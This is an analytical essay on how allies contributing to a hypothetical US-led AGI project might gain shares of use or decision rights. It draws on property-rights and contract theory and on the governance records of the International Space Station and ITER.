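# Shares of Use and Decision Rights for Allies in a US-led AGI Project

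## What is the difference between a share of use and a say in decisions?

States that build an expensive facility together can give each partner two kinds of rights in return for its contribution. A share of use is a right to a stated portion of what the facility produces or can do, such as hours on a telescope, bandwidth on a satellite or time on a computer. A decision right is a right to take part in deciding how to run the facility, by consultation, vote or veto. A state can hold either without the other. The choice matters to American allies because several writers have proposed that the United States lead a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people, though the proposals differ on how capable an AI must be to qualify.

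Suppose an ally pays for 10% of a large computing facility in the United States and receives 10% of its hours on schedule, to use as its researchers please. The United States leads the project, and the facility is subject to its law. It decides which model to train on the other 90% of the machines, when to release that model, and who else may use it. If the model behaves dangerously in a test, the ally can neither order a halt nor lift one that the United States has ordered. In an emergency, such as a war or the theft of a model, the United States decides whether the ally's 10% keeps running, unless the agreement covers that emergency and the United States abides by it.

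No US-led AGI project exists. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) described one as a partnership of the US government, its allies and private companies that would train frontier models (the most capable of their day) at heavily secured facilities. Extrapolating from trends at the time, he expected a frontier data centre in 2030 to draw 5 gigawatts and hold tens of millions of top-end chips, after cumulative investments of hundreds of billions of dollars. A tenth of that would be half a gigawatt and tens of billions of dollars. Forethought, a research organisation, would give other countries influence over a small number of decisions and leave the daily running to the United States.

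Washington has so far set up much less than this. The "Super Intelligence Force" of October 2026 is a task force that coordinates federal agencies and has 120 days to report on AI risks and standards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. That month, the United States and 16 other countries endorsed a "Kyoto Vision", pledging to widen researchers' access to AI tools, computing and experimental facilities. None of the pledges listed in IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026) concerns a jointly owned facility or a vote over one.

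The idea of repaying allies in proportion to what they put in comes from science and space. The partners in the International Space Station, for example, hold fixed percentages of its use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) observes that writers on AGI projects have mostly looked to the Manhattan Project or to CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and instead considers Intelsat, a satellite organisation. The United States has less experience with joint projects than these examples suggest. In *U.S. Experience in International Collaboration*, a chapter of a 1995 study, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found a long record of informal scientific cooperation but only limited experience with large projects that several states fund and build jointly, such as the fusion reactor ITER and the work with Russia on the Space Station. The Office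 also concluded that the overriding goal of American big science since the Second World War had been to establish and keep leadership. A host with that goal will give allies a share of use more readily than a say in decisions.

### The ladder of rights

The terms used for rights in fisheries describe the 10% case more clearly than treaty terms do. Schlager and Ostrom (1992), in *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources*, distinguished five rights that people can hold in a shared resource, and all five apply to a shared computing facility.

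| Right | In a fishery | In a computing facility | Does the 10% ally have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Enter the fishing ground | Log in, or send staff to the site | Yes |
| Withdrawal | Take the catch | Use computing hours and keep the results | Yes, up to a tenth |
| Management | Decide how, when and where people may fish, and improve the ground | Decide what to train, how to test it and what hardware to buy | No |
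| Exclusion | Decide who may enter, and how access may pass to others | Admit or bar users and members | No |
| Alienation | Sell or lease the rights of management and exclusion | Hand a seat or a vote to another state | No: it has none to sell |

The important distinction is between withdrawal and management. Someone with only access and withdrawal exercises rights that others have defined, while someone with any of the remaining three helps define them. Schlager and Ostrom call a person with only the first two rights an "authorized user", and their example is the salmon and herring fishers of Alaska. Under 1973 legislation, a commission decides how many permits each fishery gets, and it can issue more or buy some back as circumstances change. The fishers may sell their permits freely, but they have no part in setting the number of permits or the rules for fishing, so other people determine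 what the permits are worth.

An ally with a 10% share of use is in the same position as the Alaskan fishers. Even the right to resell its hours would not give it more say in decisions, though that right might well make the arrangement feel like ownership.

An ally could aim for several positions higher up the ladder without owning the facility. The net fishers of Jambudwip, an island in the Bay of Bengal, decide among themselves who sets a net where, but cannot keep newcomers out. Schlager and Ostrom call them "claimants". The cod fishers of Newfoundland are "proprietors", who control both the allocation of berths and who may enter the lottery for them, but cannot sell that control. "Owners" can sell it too. Schlager and Ostrom treat the five rights as independent of one another, so the ladder describes how people usually accumulate them in fisheries, and other combinations are possible.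 For example, a treaty could give an ally a vote on new members but no vote on training runs. Schlager and Ostrom also found that proprietors often have good reason to invest for the long term, and that even claimants manage their resource more than a simple division between owners and everyone else would suggest. An ally therefore does not need to own a facility for its contribution to make sense, though it may need more rights than a user has.

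### Who decides what the agreement left out

The ladder sorts rights that somebody has already granted. Many of the rights that will matter in an AGI project have not been specified yet, and economists have a theory about such rights.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divided the rights in a contract into specific rights, which the parties write down, and residual rights, which cover everything else. In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer, then wants a second run because the book sells well. The contract doesn't cover a second run, so the owner of the printing press decides. Grossman and Hart nearly equate ownership with this residual control, the power to decide whatever the agreement did not foresee. They separate control from payment. A shoemaker on piece rates may earn the same whether he sews at home or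 at the factory owner's machines, but the factory owner controls the machines only in the second case.

Grossman and Hart distinguish specific rights from residual rights, though people often summarise their work as a split between income rights and control rights. *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, Hart's Nobel lecture (Hart 2017), draws the contrast with income more clearly. In its example, a coal mine needs money and offers an investor a share of future profit. The share may not persuade him, because the manager can pay herself a large salary or reinvest the profit in ways that never produce a dividend, and a contract cannot list every such move. One remedy is to give the investor votes or ownership of the mine.

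The same thing can happen to the 10% ally. A host could provide every hour of computing time it promised and still make the ally's share nearly worthless. It could put the newest chips in a second facility that the agreement does not mention. It could let the ally use the computers but withhold the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which anyone with enough computing power can run. Or it could sell so much time to the ally's competitors that the ally's share gives it no advantage.

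If the agreement could cover every contingency, a share of use would protect an ally about as well as a vote, because the ally could list what it wanted as specific rights. (This assumes the host would keep its word, which is a separate problem.) The case for a say in decisions therefore depends on how much the agreement must leave open. The gaps are perhaps tolerable for a satellite or a telescope, but they are likely to be large for a facility meant to build systems with abilities nobody has yet seen.

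Hart's account of gaps in contracts also bears on what allies contribute. Suppose a company builds a power plant next to a coal mine and years later needs purer coal than the contract specifies. The mine's owner can charge a high price for the change, because buying coal elsewhere would be expensive. Economists call this hold-up. A company that foresees the problem may build at an equal distance from several mines and accept the transport costs. An ally that closes its national AI programme and builds its ministries and hospitals around the shared model is in the same position as the plant next to the mine. Keeping some AI capacity of its own is an added expense, like the transport costs, but it makes the ally less dependent on the project.

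An ally that contributes hardware, services or staff instead of cash has bargaining power over the host for as long as the host needs the next delivery and cannot get it elsewhere. Money already paid and machines already delivered give it no such power. Hart notes that buying a mine would be worth little if its manager were indispensable, because she could go on making demands as an employee. By the same reasoning, a few engineers whom nobody can replace might give their government more bargaining power than a large cash contribution.

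Giving allies more control also has drawbacks, because whatever residual control one party gains, another loses. A mine manager who needs permission for each improvement has less reason to look for improvements. Similarly, a host that gave up control might invest less, or keep its best work outside the project. Hart describes an intermediate arrangement, taken from work by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton, in which control changes hands when circumstances change. Contracts between venture capitalists and start-ups often work this way, with the investor gaining control of the board if, for example, earnings fall below a stated level. In an AGI project, an ally could have no vote in ordinary times but gain one when a model fails a named test.

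VoxEU reported after Hart's prize that he had ignored the theory in nearly all his recent work, because an argument by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole had changed his mind. The argument mainly weakens residual control as an explanation of why firms exist and where their boundaries lie. The idea still seems to hold as a description of who gets to decide when a treaty doesn't cover the question.

### The right to decide and the power to decide

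Even if allies win votes on a council of member states that has the final say on which model to train, the council may not control the decision, because the host's laboratory does the work and brings the proposals.

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. They attribute the gap between the two to information. In their model, a principal (here the council) can always overrule an agent (here the laboratory). Each tries to learn which of several projects is worth doing, and the council succeeds with probability *E* and the laboratory with probability *e*. If the council succeeds, it picks the project it prefers. If only the laboratory succeeds, the council approves the laboratory's proposal, because on average that serves the council better than guessing.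 The laboratory therefore gets its favourite project adopted with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*.

In an invented example, the council has all the formal authority but understands only one decision in five, while the laboratory understands nine in ten. If which decisions each understands is independent, the council makes a real choice 20% of the time and rubber-stamps the laboratory's choice 72% of the time. In the remaining 8%, neither knows enough and nothing happens.

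An AGI project would have several of the conditions that make this problem worse. Urgency and overload leave the principal no time to investigate. When several principals share the benefit of stepping in, each has less reason to investigate, and requiring them all to agree before overruling the agent makes stepping in even harder. An ally with a tenth of the votes gets roughly a tenth of the benefit from reading the technical file. Aghion and Tirole also show that an agent may tell a principal less because the principal can overrule it, at least when the two want sufficiently different things. An ally with a strong vote could therefore receive less of the information it needs to use that vote.

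An ally with no vote can still have real authority over a matter if the host depends on the ally's knowledge of it. For example, if the best people at testing a model for some danger work for an allied institute, the host will often accept their judgment.

For a state inside someone else's project, effective control is the thing worth measuring. This is the power to change or stop a decision that the host wants, whatever the treaty says. An ally can have less effective control than its formal rights suggest, as with the ill-informed council, or more, as with the indispensable testers.

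### Which decisions, and how much say

A demand for "a say" is too coarse to negotiate over. *When Should Control Be Shared?*, a paper on corporate control, departs from Grossman and Hart on a point that helps here. Nobody can list individual decisions in advance, but people can name classes of decision (the paper's examples include product pricing and asset sales) and assign each class by contract. For an AGI project three classes cover most of what allies would care about:

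- Safety decisions concern which tests a model must pass, and when to pause training or shut a system down.
- Deployment decisions settle who gets the model and on what terms, including price, permitted uses and access to the weights.
- Strategy decisions cover military use, the pace of development and the admission of new members.

These categories of decision overlap. A pause is a safety decision, but a long pause also sets the pace of development. A host that withholds a model from an ally, saying it is too dangerous to share, has made a deployment decision and given a safety reason for it. If the ally has a veto over deployment but not over safety, whether it can block that decision depends on who classifies it. If the treaty does not say who classifies decisions, the host will, and it will regain residual control by doing so.

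Within each class, an ally can have more or less say. The weakest form is information, where the host tells the ally what it has decided or is about to decide. Consultation requires the host to ask the ally first and listen, but the host can then go ahead regardless. With a vote, the ally's view counts towards the result, though it can still lose. Votes may be weighted by contribution, investment or use. If the host has 55% of the votes and a simple majority decides, an ally with 10% can never change the outcome. If the rule requires two thirds, the host needs support from others, but not necessarily from this ally. The ally can block a decision alone only if the rule requires more than 90%, which gives it a veto.

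A veto lets an ally block a decision, but it cannot make the host train a safer model or hand one over. It also blocks little if the host can do the same work in another building. Physical control is stronger than a veto. An ally has it when it controls something needed to carry out the decision, such as the site, the power supply, the operators, or a part that only its factories make. It can then act without winning an argument or a vote, even if it has no written right to do so.

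This order ranks the forms by how hard they make it for the host to act against the ally's wishes. The ranking is rough because, on Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, an ally that learns everything early but has no vote may change more decisions than one with a veto and only a two-page summary. The form can also differ by class of decision. A single treaty might give an ally a veto over safety thresholds, a vote on deployment, and only information about strategy.

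### What would count as evidence

History can show whether contributing to a project has ever given a partner a say in its decisions. Treaty texts alone cannot, because they record only formal authority. The test for each precedent is whether a partner changed or stopped something the host wanted, and whether its contribution gave it the power to do so.

Showing that a partner had a say in a decision requires a known host preference, an outcome that differs from it, and evidence that the partner's actions led to the difference. A right that nobody ever used is poor evidence, and so is a concession the host didn't mind making. However, a veto can work without being used if the host expects it and never makes the proposal. A record without clashes may therefore mean either that the partner was powerless or that the host avoided proposals the partner would veto, and only drafts, minutes and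 memoirs can show which.

The second question is whether something other than its contribution explains why a partner prevailed. It may have prevailed because the treaty gave every member a veto regardless of payment, because it could credibly leave and build its own system, because the host wanted its friendship for other reasons, or because the host's legislature already agreed with it. One check is to ask whether a state of similar standing that had contributed nothing would have done as well. Another, for contributions in kind, is to compare the partner's influence before and after delivery. If it got its way while the host was waiting for the partner's hardware, but no longer did once the hardware arrived, its power came from what it had yet to deliver.

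## What did the Space Station partners receive for the hardware they built?

The International Space Station is a laboratory in low Earth orbit that five partners built and run together: the United States, Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European states acting as one partner through the European Space Agency (ESA). The United States leads the project, and the other partners contributed mostly hardware and services. In January 1984 the American president invited allies to join. They signed a first agreement in 1988, Russia accepted an invitation in December 1993, and all the partners signed the current Intergovernmental Agreement in January 1998.

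Partners received both use rights and decision rights for their hardware. The Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999) includes the Agreement as a schedule. Under Article 1 of the Agreement, a partner that provides hardware for the station "acquires certain rights to use the Space Station and participates in its management". Article 9 bases the right of use on hardware alone, so a state that offered only cash would have no claim under it.

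The Agreement leaves the numbers and most of the procedures to four memoranda, one between NASA and each of the other partners. The *Memorandum of Understanding Between the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* and the Government of Japan sets out the percentages for Europe and Canada as well as Japan.

### From hardware to percentages

The Agreement distinguishes laboratories, where experiments take place, from infrastructure, which supplies things like electricity and keeps the station working. A partner that brings a laboratory keeps the use of it, except for any share it gives up in exchange for infrastructure. Japan and Europe each brought a laboratory but depend on the United States for electricity, so they give it some of their laboratory space in return.

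Japan keeps 51% of the space for experiments in its own laboratory, NASA receives 46.7% and Canada 2.3%. The same split applies to Europe's laboratory. NASA keeps 97.7% of its own laboratory and gives Canada 2.3%, while Japan and Europe get no space there. NASA's large share of the other two laboratories also reflects its work managing the whole programme and making the parts fit together.

Power and crew time follow a separate rule. The partners first set aside what the station needs for its own upkeep. NASA, Japan, Europe and Canada then divide the rest in fixed proportions. Suppose the astronauts who serve these four partners have 100 hours left for research once the upkeep is done:

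| Partner | Space in NASA's laboratory | Space in Japan's | Space in Europe's | Power and crew time | Out of 100 crew hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 97.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% | 76.6% | 76 h 36 min |
| Japan | none | 51% | none | 12.8% | 12 h 48 min |
| Europe | none | none | 51% | 8.3% | 8 h 18 min |
| Canada | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2 h 18 min |

The table does not cover Russia. Russia keeps all the laboratory space in its own part of the station and, apart from agreed exchanges, all the power and other resources it produces there.

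The same percentages apply to places in the crew. The 1998 plan was for a full crew of seven, with three places for Russia and four for the other partners to share over time. Canada's 2.3% share of those four places comes to one astronaut in roughly every eleven crews.

The 1998 memorandum gives no reason for these figures, but the 1989 memorandum between NASA and Japan does. JAXA, Japan's space agency, publishes extracts from it. The 1989 memorandum gave NASA 20% of the station's resources in return for equipment that holds experiments outside the station, and gave Canada 3%. It divided the remaining 77% equally among the American, Japanese and European laboratories, at about 25.7% each. Japan and Europe each kept half of their laboratory's portion, or 12.8%, and NASA received the rest, for a total of about 71%. By 1998 Japan still had 12.8%, but Europe's share had fallen to 8.3% and NASA's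 had risen to 76.6%.

The 1989 formula credited partners for supplying a laboratory, regardless of its cost. The Office of Technology Assessment's *International Partnerships in Large Science Projects* (1995) estimated the capital cost of the station at $38 billion for the United States, $3 billion each for Japan and Europe, and $1 billion for Canada. By these estimates, Japan bore about 7% of the four partners' costs and received 12.8% of the resources. The American figure includes $14 billion for Space Shuttle launches. Excluding them raises Japan's share of the cost to about 10%. Europe received a smaller share of the resources than Japan for the same estimated outlay. An ally that negotiates how its contribution is counted may therefore gain more than one that simply contributes more.

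### What a share is worth in practice

A partner can use its share without asking permission each year. Each partner plans its own use five years ahead, and the plan is approved automatically if it stays within the partner's allocation and does not conflict technically with anyone else's plan. The rules on outsiders and peaceful use, discussed below, still apply. The partner chooses its own users, and it can use its power and crew time anywhere on the station because the allocation belongs to the partner, not to its module.

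The share's weak point is that it applies only to what remains after upkeep. If upkeep took another 50 hours in the example above, only 50 would remain for research, and Canada's part would drop to 1 hour 9 minutes. The partners have promised to keep upkeep to a minimum, but the boards that plan it have an American chair with the final say. Canada is in much the same position as the investor in Hart's coal mine, whose share of profit depends on what the manager counts as a cost. It has some protection because NASA would lose 76.6% of any research hours that upkeep consumed. An ally in an AGI project might lack that protection, because the host could count its own military or security work as upkeep. Every ally would then receive less, while the host kept the benefit of that work.

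Partners also have to keep paying for their share of use. NASA, Japan, Europe and Canada bear the common operating costs of their part of the station in the same percentages as they receive resources, so Japan owes 12.8% each year. It can pay in services, such as planning staff or cargo flights, and the partners try to move as little money as possible. If a partner stops paying, the others meet to discuss what to do, and they may cut its allocation.

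Partners may barter or sell any part of what they hold. Japan could, for example, trade an hour of crew time for a place in NASA's laboratory, on terms the two agree. In the largest exchange in NASA's memorandum with Japan, Japan got the Shuttle launch it needed for its laboratory and agreed to supply in return a module with a centrifuge for biology experiments, related equipment and one launch of a Japanese rocket.

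Under the memorandum, the centrifuge module counts as American. The United States registers it, and registration gives a state jurisdiction over a module, so Japan, which was building the module to settle a debt, would gain no rights in it. The terms on which an ally supplied chips or a power plant to an AGI project would matter in the same way. The ally could earn continuing rights by contributing hardware under its own name, but if it handed the hardware over in exchange for something else, it would receive only that thing.

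### Who decides when the partners disagree

While the station is under construction, a control board chaired by NASA decides its configuration, the order of assembly and the connections between modules. The other partners are members, and the chair must seek consensus but may decide without it. A partner that objects can appeal to a committee that it chairs jointly with NASA, where the two chairs must decide together. During the appeal, the partner need not carry out the board chair's decision on its own hardware, but NASA may go ahead on NASA hardware.

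Once the station is operating, the highest body is the Multilateral Coordination Board, where each partner has a representative and NASA again takes the chair. Two panels under the Board plan operations and research by consensus and refer their disputes to it. The Board also tries to reach consensus, but if it can't do so in the time available, the NASA chair may decide. Unlike ITER's members, the partners have no weighted votes.

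The memoranda limit that power in several ways:

- A partner that disagrees can ask for formal consultations. Until they resolve the matter, it has the right not to carry out the decision on its own modules.
- The chair cannot settle questions that are mainly political. If the Board fails to agree on one, the partners can only consult and use the procedures for settling disputes.
- The Board cannot change rights that the memoranda specifically grant, so the chair could not cut Japan's 12.8% to 10%.

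If consultations fail, the Agreement allows a dispute to go to conciliation, mediation or arbitration, but only in a form that the partners concerned accept. No partner can therefore use these rules to force the United States before a tribunal.

The right to hold back protects Japan against some decisions much better than others. If NASA wanted to install equipment in the Japanese laboratory, Japan could refuse while consultations ran. If NASA instead decided to shut down part of its solar arrays for two weeks, leaving too little electricity for the Japanese experiments, Japan could object, but NASA owns the arrays and could switch them off without any action by Japan. A partner whose module depends on the host's power does not fully control that module.

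NASA, as host, has still more authority in emergencies. The partners agree on procedures in advance and consult on any emergency that those procedures do not cover. If there is no time to consult, or they cannot agree in time, NASA makes the decisions needed to protect the station and its crew. Under the Japanese memorandum, if an affected partner asks, NASA must afterwards give it information about what NASA did.

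The allies' strongest rights over the station as a whole concern outsiders and future additions. The Agreement requires consensus among the partners before an outside state or company may use any laboratory. Canada, with 2.3% of the power and crew time, can therefore keep an outsider's experiment out of NASA's laboratory. In Schlager and Ostrom's terms, Canada holds a right of exclusion, even though it manages very little. All the partners must also approve any transfer of modules to outsiders, and their governments must agree to any amendment of the Agreement.

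New capabilities always need the consent of the United States and of any other partner whose module or launch vehicle they would affect. A partner making significant changes to the design of an existing module only has to give early notice, though the others may ask for consultations. The host can therefore alter its own modules more freely than it can add new ones that affect another partner's.

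### Who judges whether a use is peaceful

The allies' clearest decision right over American activity came from a dispute about military use. The allies had accepted an invitation to a civil station, but the US Department of Defense wanted to be able to use it too. The historian John Logsdon recounts in Smithsonian Magazine's *How Cold War Politics Shaped International Space Station* that the Department halted the negotiations and tried to wreck them because it wanted a facility for the United States alone. It was reluctant to let foreigners near American hardware or to rely on foreign parts.

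Under Article 1, the station exists for peaceful purposes, but the partners never agreed on what "peaceful" means, and the treaty does not define it. Under Article 9.3, the partner that provided a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. Japan could therefore refuse a Pentagon experiment in the Japanese laboratory, even if the experiment would use part of NASA's 46.7% share. Japan could not stop the same experiment in the American laboratory, because that decision would belong to the United States.

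A partner may not use this right to stop another from using resources that come from the station's infrastructure. This exception protects the allies as well as the host. The United States supplies most of the electricity, and without the exception it could declare a Japanese experiment non-peaceful and refuse it power. Canada also cannot withhold the services of its robotic arm because it objects to the experiment they would support.

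Japan's right to refuse is a veto that the NASA chair probably cannot override. NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* (1998) with the Russian Space Agency lists disputes under Article 9.3 among the political questions that the chair cannot settle. The memorandum with Japan has the same rule on political questions but omits that example, and it provides for Japan to send its determinations through diplomatic channels.

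The right depends on the contribution being a physical place. A state that had given NASA $3 billion in cash would have had no module whose uses it could judge. The right covers only the partner's module, so the host can move the work to its own. In an AGI project, a similar clause could let an ally refuse military work in its own computing hall, but not elsewhere.

### Why Russia gained more control than Japan or Europe

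Russia's formal right to dissent on the Board is almost identical to Japan's, but its position is stronger in practice because of what it built and where it can give orders from.

The Japanese and European control centres manage their own modules. Moscow's mission control manages the Russian segment and, by agreement with NASA, also shares command functions for the whole station. NASA remains responsible for coordinating the overall operation, and its control centre works with Moscow's.

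Russia also supplies functions that the whole station needs to survive. A station in low orbit gradually loses height and needs engines to push it back up, and it must stay pointed in the right direction. Under NASA's memorandum with Russia, Russian hardware provides thrust for both tasks, and Russian cargo ships bring propellant. The Russian Service Module has living quarters for three people, and a docked Soyuz capsule can bring three people home. If Russia declined to carry out a decision on its own modules, it could leave the engines unfired, while Japan has no comparable way to affect the rest of the station.

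Russia's hardware was on the critical path, the chain of tasks in which any delay holds up the entire project. Under the 1998 schedule, the first Russian module would launch in December 1998 and a permanent crew would become possible in January 1999. That crew would need Russian living quarters and a Russian rescue craft. The Japanese laboratory was not due until 2001, and a delay to it would only have left the crew with fewer experiments to run.

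Russia's places in the crew quite closely matched the capacity it provided. While the crew numbered three, Russia and the United States began with equal shares of the places and research time. In the planned crew of seven, Russia had three places, the number of people its module could house and its capsule could rescue. NASA planned to provide living quarters and a rescue vehicle for the other four, whose places went to NASA, Japan, Europe and Canada.

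Diplomacy also helps explain Russia's position. The preamble to the Russian memorandum refers to the April 1993 summit between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin and to a series of later joint statements. Washington evidently wanted Russia in the project for more than engineering reasons. Russia also had a credible alternative, since it had operated its own station, Mir, for years. These facts help explain why Russia received an invitation and good terms, so its position cannot be attributed entirely to its hardware. They explain the details less well, because a general wish for good relations would not by itself have produced three seats, a share in commanding the station, or Russia's full ownership of what its modules produce.

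Russia's arrival may also have improved the terms for everyone else. Under the 1989 memorandum with Japan, the NASA chair of the Coordination Board could already decide without consensus. That text did not yet include the right to hold back on one's own modules during consultations over a Board decision, or the rule that kept political questions away from the chair. Both appear in the 1998 memoranda with Russia, Japan and Canada. The timing suggests that the older partners benefited from Russia's bargaining power, though the texts don't show who asked for the changes. (The right to hold back while appealing a construction decision was already there in 1989.)

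NASA planned its own rescue vehicle so that it would not depend on Russia for everything, and Europe agreed to supply spacecraft that could also raise the station's orbit. An ally that counts on supplying something the project can't proceed without should expect the host to look for a second supplier.

### The Canadian arm

Canada supplied a robotic arm and related equipment that move and attach modules, maintain the outside of the station and support astronauts on spacewalks. The Agreement calls this contribution "an essential part of the Space Station", stronger language than it uses for the Japanese and European laboratories. If being indispensable were enough to gain control, Canada should have received nearly as much control as Russia.

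NASA's *MoU on Space Station Cooperation* (1998) with Canada gave Canada 2.3% of the resources and the same appeal and dissent rights as Japan. The treaty also weakened Canada's threat to leave. Any partner may withdraw with a year's notice, and the partners will then try to agree on terms, but Article 28 places an additional duty on Canada alone. If Canada withdraws, it must ensure that the United States can keep using and operating the Canadian equipment, and must quickly provide any necessary drawings, software, spare parts or other items that the United States requests. The two countries would negotiate a withdrawal agreement, with fair payment for whatever passed to the United States.

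The Agreement's stated reason for this duty is that Canada's contribution is essential. The United States recognised that it could not easily do without the arm and secured it in advance. It obtained no such promise from Russia, whose contribution would have been harder to take over anyway. Drawings and spare parts might be enough to keep an arm working, but replacing a continuing supply of propellant and rescue capsules would take factories, rockets and trained crews.

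Canada had made most of its contribution once its robotic arm was in orbit, while Russia has to keep making deliveries. An ally that gives an AGI project a finished computing cluster, along with its manuals and passwords, would be in a position like Canada's.

### Did any partner change what Washington wanted?

The dispute over military use comes closest to meeting the test of effective control. The Pentagon was known to prefer a purely American facility and did not get one. The allies also gained a veto over military work in their own laboratories, a right that came directly from having built them. But the Pentagon was only one part of the US government. The president had invited the allies, so they may have prevailed because the White House was already on their side. The United States also remained free to decide which uses of its own modules were acceptable, which was probably what the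 Pentagon cared about most.

Russia could block things NASA wanted, because NASA could not run the station without it. The treaty and the memoranda establish that bargaining position but record no case of Russia using it to overturn an American decision. The two sides still needed each other in orbit after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. NASA's *Multilateral Coordination Board Joint Statement* records that the Russian agency Roscosmos attended the Board that July, when the partners discussed operating the station beyond 2024.

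Japan, Europe and Canada had much less influence over the plan for the station as a whole. American officials had hoped that foreign commitments would deter changes to the station by making them diplomatically awkward, according to American Foreign Relations' *Outer Space*, but the United States redesigned it repeatedly. Delays mattered to Japan because its share of laboratory space, power and crew time would begin only once its laboratory was attached, checked and fitted out. The 1989 memorandum scheduled the first part of the laboratory to launch in 1997, but by 1998 the date had moved to 2001. Whatever caused the delay, Japan had to wait four more years to use its 12.8%.

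## Did building the parts of ITER give its members control of the project?

ITER is an experimental nuclear fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its builders hope it will show that fusion can work as a source of energy. The European Union hosts it and shares the work with China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States under a treaty the seven signed in November 2006.

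Unlike the Space Station partners, ITER's members have votes that grow with their contributions, and they contribute mostly hardware. If building a project's parts can give members a say in running it, it should do so at ITER.

Under the negotiated terms in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), the EU bears 45.46% of the estimated construction cost and each of the other six members bears 9.09%. The members valued construction at about $3.6 billion in 1989 prices, so a 9.09% share came to about $325 million. Members contribute more than 80% of the resources in kind. The negotiators divided the components into about 90 packages and shared them out among the members. Each member supplies its packages through a domestic agency, which orders them from industry and delivers them.

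This division made the members depend heavily on one another. The United States builds the central solenoid, a large magnet at the core of the machine, but Japan makes all the conductor that goes into it. Six members make the conductor for another set of magnets, with shares ranging from 7% for China to 25% for Japan.

Splitting up the work this way has political advantages. In *Science Mega-Project Communities*, Robinson (2019) drew on more than seventy interviews to compare CERN, ITER and the Space Station. He concluded that a well-designed funding system lets states commit to such projects and maintains support for them at home.

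### How contribution turns into votes

Article 6 of the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) gives overall direction of the project to a Council of all seven members. The treaty requires the weight of each member's vote to reflect its contribution but leaves the numbers to the Council's rules of procedure. The negotiators' draft of those rules gave the EU three votes during construction and everyone else one, and a decision needed six of the nine. Together, the treaty and the draft rules divide the Council's main decisions as follows:

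| Decision | Rule | Who can block it during construction |
|---|---|---|
| Total budget, cost shares, choice of Director-General, main management structure, new members, proposed treaty amendments | Unanimity | Any member |
| Annual budget and project plan, senior staff, technical changes to the agreed design | Consensus if possible, otherwise a weighted vote | The EU with one other member, or any four of the others |
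| Moving a component from one member to another | As above, with the consent of the members concerned | As above, or any member concerned |
| Matters of safety, licensing and environmental protection | As above, with the EU's agreement | As above, or the EU alone |

ITER members that contribute more get more votes, though not in strict proportion. The EU has a third of the votes and bears a little under half the cost, while each of the other six members has 11% of the votes and bears 9% of the cost. Those six can outvote the EU, which hosts the project, because together they have exactly the six votes needed. According to the European Commission, the negotiators wanted to respect relative contributions without giving any member a dominant position.

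Once the reactor is running, the shares change. The EU is to pay 34% of the operating costs, Japan and the United States 13% each, and the other four members 10% each. Under the draft rules, the EU would have six of the 20 votes, Japan and the United States three each, and the others two each. The three largest contributors would have 12 votes between them but could not decide alone, because a decision needs 11 votes from at least four members.

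The votes follow the agreed shares of the cost, not what members actually spend. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Bold Ambition*, the estimated cost of the American contribution rose from $1.1 billion originally to between $4 billion and $6.5 billion by 2016, but under the draft rules the United States would still have had one vote in nine.

Voting weights do not matter on the largest questions. South Korea can block a change to the total budget or the appointment of a Director-General, as the EU can, though it contributes about a fifth as much. This veto comes with membership, so an equal member that paid entirely in cash would also have it.

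The Council meets in private unless it decides otherwise, and there seems to be no public record of it settling a question by weighted vote. It unanimously approved management reforms at a difficult moment in February 2014, according to ITER (2014). The voting weights may still influence what members accept without a vote.

### Who held the contracts

The treaty also set up a central body, the ITER Organization, under a Director-General. It has wide formal powers over the hardware. The negotiators made it responsible for controlling the design, setting the technical specifications and delivery schedules, managing changes and assembling the machine.

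The members' domestic agencies, rather than ITER's central organization, held most of the contracts. For a typical component, the central organization and a domestic agency signed an arrangement that set out the work. The agency then chose a supplier, with the central organization taking part in the evaluation, and ran the contract itself. The central organization could gain direct technical control over a supplier, including a role in stopping work, only if the agency agreed to delegate it. In exceptional cases the central organization could take over the purchase, but only by agreement.

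The negotiators required an agency that got into difficulty to work out a recovery plan with the Director-General. If the two could not agree on one, the agency had to give the central organization enough money to procure the component itself. That remedy would come only after the original supplier had failed, and it still depended on a member government paying.

Design changes caused particular trouble. If the central organization decides that a component needs a thicker wall and the supplier wants another €5 million to make it, the member's agency has to find the money because it runs the contract. The member's government still receives credit for the component at a value fixed in advance, whatever the final cost. Under the draft financial rules, a member could ask the Council for a remedy if the extra cost passed a threshold, but it had to prove both the cost and that it could not absorb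 the change in some other way. The agency therefore has good reason to argue before it accepts the change.

Europe took on seven of the nine sectors of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will contain the fusion reaction, and South Korea took on the other two. According to *Pull together for fusion*, the two contractors used different manufacturing techniques and tolerances, although the central organization had to assemble the sectors into one vessel. Any modification affected other components, and proposals went back and forth between the central organization, the members and their suppliers. The article put the cost to ITER at tens of millions of euros.

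When manufacturing of the vessel fell behind, the Council urged the central organization to develop a recovery strategy "in close cooperation with Domestic Agencies", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *ITER project reaches licensing milestone but concerns over schedule remain*. The central organization could not instruct the manufacturers, but the agencies of the governments on the Council could. Each government may have hesitated to press another too hard, since its own components might be the next to run late.

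In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the central organization had formal authority over the design, but the agencies had much of the real authority. The agencies' authority covered only their own components. Europe could hold up a change to its sectors of the vessel, but that gave it no control over the American magnet or the order of ITER's experiments.

### The 2013 assessment

The treaty requires an independent assessment of ITER's management every two years. An American firm led by William Madia, a former director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, carried out the third in 2013. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014) quotes the assessment's leaked summary: "The project is in a malaise and could drift out of control."

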